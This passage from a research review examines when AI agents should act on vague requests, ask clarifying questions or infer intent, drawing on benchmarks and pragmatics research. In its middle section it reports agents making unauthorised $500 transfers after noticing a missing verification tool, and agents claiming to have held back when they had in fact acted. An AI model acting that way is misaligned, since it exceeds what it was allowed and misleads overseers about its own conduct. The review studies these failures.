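| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |

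About half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked at random would have been right about half the time. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than that. The labels may partly explain this, because even a shopping request labeled complete leaves some details open, and one with details removed can still sound natural. The omission is more obvious in a request like "Put a mug somewhere," which doesn't specify a location.

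When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete chores that prompted a question from GPT-5.1 fell from 48% to 4%. The model had apparently detected many of the gaps but seldom rated them as critical.

The extra reporting may also distract the model from the task. Average success across the benchmarks fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two. A difference that small could be chance, but on simulations of real websites GPT-5.1's success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found cases where the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and very little on what to do. GPT-5.1's reported confidence was also higher than its success rate with every method and on every benchmark, so a reported confidence of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of success.

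Matsnev expects more from training models to judge their own uncertainty than from better prompts, and cites the SAGE-Agent project, where training raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

An agent that proceeds with an unclear request may have missed the gap, or noticed it and carried on. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these cases by giving ten models the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions twice. One prompt asked whether each question was ambiguous, and the other asked for an answer. GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but asked a clarifying question about only 0.3% of them when prompted to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, but it also asked about 5.4% of the clear questions.

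Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it, and suggest that training rewards answering directly over asking a question. Their figures are weaker evidence of recognition than they first appear. GPT-4.1 also labelled 52% of the clear questions as ambiguous. About 66% of the questions it flagged were ambiguous, compared with 57.5% if it had picked at random. Each model's average accuracy across ambiguous and clear questions was between 51% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, since Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's labels often miss valid readings, but the figures still don't show that models can reliably tell which questions are ambiguous.

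The two prompts also encouraged different behavior, since one explained what makes a question ambiguous and the other told the model to answer. The models were fairly old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the newer GPT-5.4 asked for clarification noticeably more often in the tests of research questions described earlier.

Relevant documents can make it harder for a model to notice that a request leaves something open. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o flagged 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%. It also became better at recognising clear ones, so the passages seem to have made questions in general look more answerable. A long payment history could have the same effect on a request for "the usual", because it contains many amounts to choose from.

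*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on whether they held back from acting when they should. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a failing tool. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

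The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back from 59% of those they shouldn't have. They passed about 51% of the pairs with a missing value and 39% of those with an ambiguous action, which is consistent with missing values being easier to notice than ambiguity. They were no more careful when the task would change something than when it only involved writing a report.

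When an agent should have held back, one of four things happened:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but didn't clearly refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Some of these failures came after the agent had noticed the problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In tasks where a problem such as conflicting records appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the warning had appeared in a tool's output. The agent had access to the warning in those cases, but it may not have understood it.

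Both weaknesses are therefore real, but the failure to act is easier to fix. A developer can write a rule that sends every flagged request back to the customer, as Matsnev did, and a program can block any payment whose payee matches two saved names, regardless of the model's output. With Matsnev's rule in place, GPT-5.1 still let through nine in ten incomplete shopping requests, because it gave them uncertainty scores too low to be flagged. It may have kept its scores low to avoid asking, which the experiment can't rule out.

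A rule that forces a clarifying question also depends on the accuracy of the flags that trigger it. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification every time it labelled a request as ambiguous, it would have done so for about half of the requests that were already clear.

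## Inferring what the person meant

The strongest argument against clarifying questions is that people leave out details they expect the listener to supply, so a request that omits them is usually still clear. A bank clerk who had served the customer for years, for example, would probably pay Sam Ortiz without asking which Sam she meant. If most requests are like hers, a good agent seldom needs to ask, and one that asks often is bad at inferring what people mean.

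### What a cooperative listener can supply

The classic account of this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and expect each other to contribute whatever its purpose requires at each stage. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped more specific maxims under four headings:

- *Quantity*: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
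- *Quality*: try to say what is true, and don't say things without adequate evidence.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners use these expectations to infer more than a speaker states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver says she is low on petrol and her passenger replies that there is a station around the corner. She infers that the station is open, because his remark would otherwise be irrelevant. He could cancel the inference by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

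Grice wrote mostly about exchanging information, but thought his scheme should also cover directing other people's actions. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* gives a similar example, in which a dinner guest says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes. The host passes the one the guest can't reach, since nobody would ask for a dish already in front of them.

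When a customer tells an agent to "pay Sam the usual", the agent can treat the missing surname as evidence that she means the more obvious Sam. A cooperative speaker would have said so if she had meant a Sam she rarely pays, or an amount she had never paid before.

Grice's account applies when both sides are working towards a shared goal and know it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A customer and her bank's agent probably share the goal of getting the rent paid. A shopping agent that earned commission would interpret her requests less reliably, because a short request would leave it room to conclude that she wanted the more expensive product.

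### The two Sams as a calculation

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's idea into a formula, now known as the rational speech act model. A listener works backwards from a word to the thing the speaker probably had in mind, using Bayes' rule:

P(thing | word) ∝ P(word | thing) × P(thing)

P(thing) is the prior, the chance that the speaker would refer to that thing. P(word | thing) is the likelihood, the chance that someone who meant that thing would choose that word. The listener multiplies the two for each candidate and scales the results so they add up to 1.

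The model assumes speakers prefer words that fit fewer objects. Suppose a speaker must use one word to pick out one object from a set containing a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. For the blue circle, "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so the model predicts "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so the model predicts each word half the time. If the objects were equally likely to begin with, a listener who hears "blue" should assign a 60% probability to the blue square and 40% to the blue circle.

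To test the model, Frank and Goodman had one group of people bet on which word a speaker would use. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, which measured the prior. A third group heard a real word and bet on the object. The prior alone hardly predicted the third group's bets (correlation 0.19). Combined with the likelihood, it predicted them almost perfectly (0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100).

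The same calculation works for the payment. Suppose 18 of the customer's last 20 payments to a Sam went to Ortiz, which gives him a prior of 0.9. Suppose also that she says "the usual" in half of her requests to pay her landlord, but in only one in 20 requests to pay a plumber, whose bills vary.

| | Sam Ortiz | Sam Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, from her payment history | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that she would say "the usual" | 0.5 | 0.05 |
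| Prior × likelihood | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Chance that she means him | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The words "the usual" have cut the chance that she means Reid from 10% to about 1.1%. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If Reid had mended her boiler that week, the two Sams might have started out equally likely, and "the usual" would have left a 9% chance that she meant him.

The phrase is much weaker evidence about the amount. She is about as likely to say "the usual" if her rent is £950 as if it is £980, so the agent is left with whatever it believed before she spoke.

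### Behaviour as evidence

What people do also shows what they want. If the customer had just opened a message from her landlord, the agent would have another reason to choose Ortiz. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by assuming that others act fairly efficiently. An observer considers each possible goal, works out how likely the actions would be if that were the goal, and combines this with a prior:

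P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When a dot went around the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached faster through the gap. They were drawing conclusions from what the dot hadn't done, much as an agent might if the customer hadn't opened the plumber's invoice.

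A person giving instructions is trying to communicate something. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this situation as a game between a human and a robot, which later researchers call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but it depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over what those preferences might be and treats the human's behaviour as evidence about them. Because the reward is shared, both players gain when the robot learns these preferences, so the human has a reason to teach them.

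In one example, a human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that saw this might conclude that she strongly preferred paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that infers she values them about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

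Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the robot weren't there is not always the best way to teach it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their solutions, the human taught and the robot interpreted her behaviour as teaching. The customer may be doing something similar when she adds "for the flat". The bank doesn't need those words, so she may have included them to help the agent choose the right Sam.

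For years researchers could solve these games only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals a player could have. In a study with human players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions players needed to finish a building.

### Combining instructions with actions

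*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) tests an assistant called CLIPS that uses both the person's actions and their instructions as evidence. CLIPS models the person as having a joint plan with the assistant and mentioning only part of it. For each possible goal, it calculates how well the person's actions fit a plan for reaching that goal, and it uses a language model to estimate how likely the instruction would be under that plan. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

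The tests of CLIPS used 30 puzzles, in which a player needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems, and 25 simulated household tasks. In one household task, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" CLIPS has to infer that she wants three of each, just as Grice's helper has to know how many screws to hand over.

| Evidence the assistant used | Probability it gave the true goal, puzzles | Probability it gave the true goal, household tasks |
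|---|---|---|
| Instruction and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people also rated the puzzles and gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. No method could have reached 1, because the evidence sometimes fitted several goals equally well.

Even then, an assistant can sometimes help without finding out which goal is right. In one puzzle with two red doors, the player asked for a red door to be unlocked, and CLIPS chose the one that led to both likely gems. The customer's agent can't do this, because no single payment would be right whichever Sam the customer meant.

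The test favoured CLIPS in some ways. The simulated person cooperated much as CLIPS assumes, and the list of goals was short enough for CLIPS to check every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach stops working when there are too many possibilities, and that an assistant should ask when it is unsure enough.

More recent systems use language models for more of the inference. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model suggests what someone might prefer and estimates how they would then act. Either ordinary code or the model itself applies Bayes' rule. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar method for a robot that builds something with a person whose target is private.

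No one can give a kitchen robot a complete list of the goals a person might have. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that uses a language model to suggest possible dishes and revises them as the person works. When someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, the robot fetches pasta without asking. It can't tell which sauce they want, so it asks, "Do you want red or white sauce?" The robot made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that used only the person's words or only their actions.

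More elaborate reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah et al., 2026) compared two ways of interpreting 400 ambiguous household instructions. In one, a model infers the person's goal and then works out what to do. The other first adds a written scene and a picture for each step, both generated from the original text. None of the 16 comparisons, across four models and four levels of difficulty, showed a significant difference. Each covered only 100 instructions, so the study could have missed small effects, but the result makes sense because the pictures couldn't add facts missing from the text. Likewise, an agent that thinks longer about "the usual" won't discover a rent rise that isn't in its records.

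### Agents that adapt to one person

The hardest level in that benchmark contains instructions that an agent can't resolve without strong expectations about what people prefer. A personalised agent tries to learn those expectations from one person's preferences and history. *ProPerSim* (2025) distinguishes personalisation from proactivity, which means offering help or starting a conversation before the person asks, and notes that researchers had mostly studied the two separately.

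Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained one model to do both, although by "proactive" they mainly mean asking useful questions. They made precise tasks vague and had another model play users with different preferences, such as not wanting to be asked questions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this work as part of a wider effort to train agents on simulated users who are increasingly vague, emotional or individual.

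Sun and colleagues rewarded the agent for finishing the task, asking questions that were easy to answer, and respecting the user's preferences. On vague software tasks, its score for finding the code that needed changing rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100, about level with GPT-5's 55.8. It also learned to ask at least one question in every vague task, up from half of them, while still asking few when the instructions were precise. When it was rewarded only for finishing tasks, it became worse at following users' preferences.

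Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the agents. GPT-5 asked questions far less often than the trained agent, and participants often complained that it asked too few. Yet it solved 85% of the problems, compared with 71% for the trained agent, and received a marginally higher overall rating (3.79 against 3.75). Some participants found the trained agent's questions excessive or generic.

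This partly supports the view that a capable agent can manage with fewer questions, at least in programming, where it can often find the answer by reading the code. It is weaker evidence that an agent can learn what a particular person wants from a task, because the preferences in the training were mostly about how to communicate. An agent can learn that a customer dislikes questions and still not know details such as her rent.

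### Where inference fails

A new customer has no payment history, so her agent has to rely on what other people usually mean. As the tests of unstated requirements suggested, models already fill many gaps from habits learned in training. Most tenants pay their whole rent, for example, but a customer who shares a flat may send only her half. An agent that relied on typical tenants could get almost everyone else's rent right but overpay for her every month, so its mistakes would repeatedly affect people with unusual habits.

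CLIPS avoids this by giving every goal the same prior, but that works only when the instruction and the actions provide enough evidence to distinguish the goals. Baker and colleagues point out that inferring goals requires strong prior knowledge, because many goals can explain the same behaviour.

The customer's own history can also mislead the agent if her circumstances have changed. Suppose she paid £950 for 11 months and £980 last month. An agent that only counted payments would give £950 a 92% probability. But suppose rents go up about once a year, while tenants make a one-off extra payment about once every four years. A new rent is then four times as likely as a one-off payment to explain the £980, so £980 is the better guess, with a probability of 80%.

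People seem to allow for changes in a person's goal when they infer what that person wants. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the model that best matched human judgments included goals that could change along the way, so recent actions counted for more than old ones. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, by contrast, the human's preferences stay fixed.

An agent's earlier guesses can also contaminate the history. When CLIPS infers a person's goal, it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence of what she wants. Otherwise, an assistant that hadn't moved yet might conclude that she didn't need help. A bank's agent should likewise give its own past guesses less weight than amounts the customer entered or approved.

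Inferring what someone meant also depends on their having chosen their words with some care. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports that, in a study with children and adults as speakers, listeners considered the speaker's reasoning ability. Someone typing on a crowded train may write "Sam" without remembering that she has two contacts with that name, so an agent shouldn't read much into her choice of words.

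Even when the inference is accurate, the customer doesn't see the choice that a form would have shown. If 10,000 customers made the same request and the 1.1% estimate was right for all of them, about 110 would have their rent sent to a plumber and would see the same "Done" as everyone else. How much that matters depends on how much harm a wrong payment causes.

### Guessing openly

The agent can act on its best guess and still reveal the gap in the request by stating what it assumed. For example, it could reply, "I'll pay Sam Ortiz £980 on Friday 11 December. I've assumed last month's £980 is your new rent." The customer doesn't have to answer a question or fill in a form, but she can see the two choices the agent made for her and correct them before Friday.

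Grice's examples support this. He expected a partner in practical work to hand over the right number of screws and to "make it clear what contribution he is making". In his account, speakers can also cancel an inference, as the passenger could by admitting he didn't know whether the station was open. But the customer can cancel the agent's inference about her rent only if she knows the agent has made it.

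Stating every assumption would make the important ones easy to miss. The agent doesn't need to report that it chose 9 a.m. over noon, but it should state the payee and the amount, since another reasonable reading of the request would have changed who got the money or how much. Customers may still skim the message, particularly after months of correct payments, so a stated assumption protects them less than a field they have to fill in.

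The agent may also not notice that it has made an assumption, for example after an incomplete search for "Sam". It should therefore always show the full name and exact amount, so that a customer who meant Sam Reid can spot the mistake.

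## Deciding whether to ask, and what

Asking a question makes the customer settle the point before any money moves, which stating an assumption does not. But answering takes her time, so the agent needs a way to decide which gaps to ask about.

### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats asking as one of three options. Its example is LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, based on what it had learned from about 1,000 earlier messages. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

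LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which means the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then for each option:

expected utility = p × (value if she wants one) + (1 − p) × (value if she doesn't)

Horvitz scored outcomes from 0 to 1 but left the actual values open. Suppose they are as follows:

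| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Draft it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

Drafting the appointment is then worth p, asking is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. LookOut should do nothing when the probability is below 25%, draft the appointment when it is above 80%, and ask in between. If questions annoyed this user so much that asking was worth only 0.5, LookOut should never ask, because either drafting or doing nothing would be worth more at every probability.

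The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is more disruptive to a user who is concentrating on something else, so the software should be surer before it acts. Doing nothing is worse for a user in a hurry, so the software should act with less certainty. LookOut let users set the values used to calculate the two thresholds, or set the thresholds directly.

Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. He recorded how long several users spent reading a message before turning to the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut delayed its offers to match. Similarly, if a customer writes to a bank's agent on Tuesday about a payment for Friday, the agent can wait to ask its question until she next opens the app.

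The paper describes a design and doesn't report testing whether it helped people get more done. But its rule doesn't depend on how the software estimates the probability, so it applies equally well to a language model.

### What an answer is worth

The customer has already told her bank's agent to pay Sam, so doing nothing is seldom right. The agent has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking. Let p now be the probability that the guess is wrong, L the loss if the agent acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question, including the interruption. Acting loses p × L on average, while asking costs c, if the customer always gives the right answer. The agent should therefore ask when

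p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

The left side of the first version is the value of information, or how much the expected result improves when the agent gets an answer before acting. In the second version, the threshold is the loss from asking the question divided by the loss from making the error.

Suppose a payment to the wrong Sam costs £400 on average, allowing for the chance that the plumber returns the money. A wrong amount costs £10 in inconvenience, since the customer can easily correct it next month, and a question costs £1. The calculation in the previous section gave a 1.1% chance that she meant Sam Reid. Suppose the chance of a wrong amount is 30%.

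| | Payee | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 1.1% | 30% |
| Cost of a wrong guess | £400 | £10 |
| Expected loss without a question | £4.40 | £3.00 |
| Net gain from asking | £3.40 | £2.00 |
| Ask if the chance of error is above | 0.25% | 10% |

Both questions are worth asking, but if the agent can ask only one, it should ask about the payee. Ranking the questions by entropy would instead favor the amount, because the agent is far more uncertain about it (0.88 bits, against 0.09 for the payee).

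For cheap mistakes, such as a forecast for the wrong city, the threshold can exceed 100%, in which case the agent should never ask.

The calculation assumes the customer knows the answer. She knows who her landlord is, but she may not remember whether the rent went up. If r is the share of wrong guesses that her answer would correct, the condition becomes r × p × L > c. With r at a quarter, the question about the amount saves only 75p and is no longer worth the £1 cost of asking. The agent might do better to ask her to check her landlord's last letter, which takes her more effort but makes a right answer much more likely.

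An answer can also be useful more than once. If the agent records that the rent is now £980, it won't need to ask again in January, so one interruption may prevent several wrong payments.

The weak point in this calculation is p, the agent's estimate of the chance that the payee is wrong. Asking would still be worthwhile if the agent had overestimated p fourfold. But if it had put p at 0.1%, the expected loss would have been £0.40 and it would have paid without asking. Language models' stated confidence is often higher than their results justify, as the tests of detection showed, and few people could tell 0.1% from 1% by judgement either. For errors this expensive, a bank may do better with the fixed rule described earlier, which stops any payment whose payee matches two saved names.

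### What agents gain by asking

The value of an answer is easy to measure in programming, because automatic tests show whether the finished code works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 500 problem reports from open-source projects, leaving out much of the detail. Six models then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the full report, with the short report alone, and with the short report plus a chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report and a list of the files that needed changing. If neither contained the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information.

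Every model did significantly better when it asked questions than when it had only the short report, and the largest improvement was 74%. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But the researchers had to require questions to get these results, because the models hardly ever asked otherwise.

A second experiment made questions optional and gave each model either a full or a short report at random. The instructions came in three strengths. Neutral instructions told the model it could ask if anything was unclear, moderate ones told it to check that it had everything it needed before proceeding, and strong ones told it questions were critical to success. Each cell below gives the share of short reports that prompted a question, followed by the share of full reports that did.

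| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and made DeepSeek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was among the best in the group at programming. Only Claude Sonnet 4 became more selective, asking about more of the short reports and fewer of the full ones. A developer who adds a line such as "ask if anything is unclear" therefore can't predict its effect without testing it on the model in use.

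These models are old now, and the missing details were more obvious than they usually are in practice. The short reports left out code and error messages that real users tend to include even in vague reports. The researchers counted questions only in the first three turns, since a model that didn't ask early rarely asked later.

The best questioners, the two Claude Sonnet models, read the code first. They then asked about four questions on average, mostly about things they couldn't learn from the code. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, asked the user six questions, some of them about things it could have found for itself. It sometimes got a file's location from the user and then searched the code for the same file anyway. For the bank's agent, the equivalent is to look through the saved payees and past payments before asking the customer. The search requires nothing of her and may bring the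 chance of an error below the threshold.

Claude Sonnet 4 got better results when it could ask questions, but it took more steps, averaging 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

### Telling an agent that questions are costly

More recent models ask more readily. In the tests with missing information described earlier, Pu and colleagues also gave agents a tool to question a simulated user. On 100 incomplete tasks involving a wide range of software tools, GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 73% and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. The share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts rose by 32, 31 and 21 percentage points respectively.

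The kind of work also made a difference. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81%, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% of those tasks with no help from its questions, so it may have had less reason to ask.

Pu and colleagues compared the models by their gain per question, and GPT-5.2 scored poorly because it asked so many. This measure can mislead because it can favor a model that rarely asks, even if that model improves less overall. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question of any model, but it asked in only 18% of runs and its success rate rose by 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.2. The measure also doesn't show whether the next question is worth asking, which is what the customer needs to know.

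Another of their experiments helps answer that. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same incomplete tasks with different descriptions of the user, with 300 runs per description. The last column gives the gain in average partial-progress score over an agent that couldn't ask.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, and not to be interrupted unless the result would otherwise be wrong | 124 | 16.7 |
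| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

When a sentence in its instructions was the only sign that the user was busy, the agent sensibly asked a third fewer questions than it did with no description of the user, and it kept about 70% of the gain. Results with the other descriptions show that further questions quickly became less useful. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3.

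Whether the trade-off was good for the busy user depends on how much she values a point of progress compared with avoiding an interruption. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking (the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when it asks too much) but don't quantify them. They leave the full calculation to future work, so their experiment shows that agents can adjust when asking is more of a burden, but not that they adjust by the right amount.

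They also had a model look for faults in the questions. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. The most common fault was combining several questions in one. The bank's agent would have reason to do this too, since "Sam Ortiz, and is it £950 or £980?" could prevent both errors for little more trouble than a single question. But a customer in a hurry might reply "yes", which would leave the amount unclear.

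### Questions people can answer

A question is useless if the person can't answer it, however important the gap. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), two of whom had worked on Ambig-SWE, studied what makes a question answerable. They had GPT-5 and a smaller version of it write questions about 500 incomplete problem reports. A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer but the incomplete version didn't. Four features were more common among the answerable questions, but none of the differences was large.

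| What helps | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for evidence the person can share | "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asking for an exact value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Asking for something small | A ten-line script that shows the fault | "Describe your entire architecture" |
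| Asking for something the person can do or see | Run a test and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The unanswerable questions mostly require the person to do the expert's job. A bank's agent would make the same mistake if it asked the customer which payment scheme to use. It should ask when the landlord needs the money and choose the scheme itself.

The researchers found that a coding agent's success fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 incomplete reports. Missing details of the error seemed to do the most damage, ahead of missing advice on how to write the fix, but their estimates of the damage overlapped too much to make the order certain.

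They used both findings to train CLARITI, a small model that asks one round of questions before a separate agent starts on the code. In training, CLARITI earned rewards for questions that the report hadn't already answered, that were specific to the problem, that the user could answer and that concerned the more valuable kinds of information. On 250 new problems, the results were:

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
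|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three problems out of 250, so it is fairer to say that the two did equally well and that CLARITI needed about two fewer questions. One report described stray spaces in a PDF. Among other things, GPT-5 asked for the intermediate file used to make the PDF, and asked whether the spaces in it were explicit or came from the typesetting program's own spacing. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, a short example and the software versions. In another case, GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable, and CLARITI asked nothing.

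When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions and retrained the model, it still asked 2.5 questions per problem, but the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems, barely better than with no questions at all. In the terms used above, r had fallen so low that the answers hardly changed the result, while the user still had to deal with the questions.

CLARITI hasn't solved this problem. Only about 37% of its questions were answerable by the researchers' measure, similar to GPT-5. This measure is rough, because someone who reports a fault may know things they didn't write down, or may be unable to explain what they did write.

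### Training agents to ask selectively

CLARITI learned mainly what to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to judge when to ask as well. Their main test uses questions about tables in company accounts. One question, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", doesn't specify a year, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

They first tried prompts alone, on a small model from 2024. A prompt that told the model to ask before answering made it ask every time. When a more flexible prompt let it choose, it asked about 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Its questions could also be poor. For the table with two years, it asked "Could you provide more context?", the simulated user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028. The trained model asked which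 period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and gave the right answer, 73,260.

The training method, CIGAsk, scores two things separately. To score the content of a question, a fixed copy of the model estimates how probable the right answer is with the user's reply and without it:

score = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Asking "Could you provide more context?" scores almost nothing, because the reply doesn't make the right answer more probable. The second score is for the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking when the question is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for not asking when it is ambiguous or for asking when it is clear. Answering a clear question directly scores 0.

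After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. When Li and colleagues left out the score for the decision whether to ask, it did so on only 17.1% of the ambiguous ones. Leaving out the score for content had less effect on how often the model asked, but made its answers after a clarifying question worse.

Asking for clarification on 26.0% of clear questions is more of a problem than it looks, because only 16% of this dataset is ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so six in ten of its interruptions would be needless. Ambiguous requests may well be rarer in a banking app, in which case that share would be higher.

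The result shows that a small model can learn a skill that prompts failed to bring out. Prompting can still work on some models, since Claude Sonnet 4 became quite selective in the Ambig-SWE tests when the instructions were strong enough.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a similar score, but for customer-service tasks where the agent has to act. Its Clarifier is a very small model that earns a reward when the user's reply makes the user's true goal more probable. Asking nothing earns zero, and a needless question can earn less because irrelevant text may make the goal harder to predict.

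Across five different agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained Clarifier, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that had no such training, the agents' success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than without questions, even though it asked 2.6 questions per task. The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another model rated as good, but one agent's success on airline tasks then fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, which suggests that highly rated questions may not help.

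The gain was only 3.7 points, but missing information wasn't the agents' main difficulty. One agent completed 15.4% of tasks with the vague request, 17.8% with the Clarifier's help and 18.0% when it had the user's whole goal from the start. The Clarifier had recovered nearly everything that questions could, and the remaining failures had other causes. When the researchers instead forced it to ask more and more questions, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

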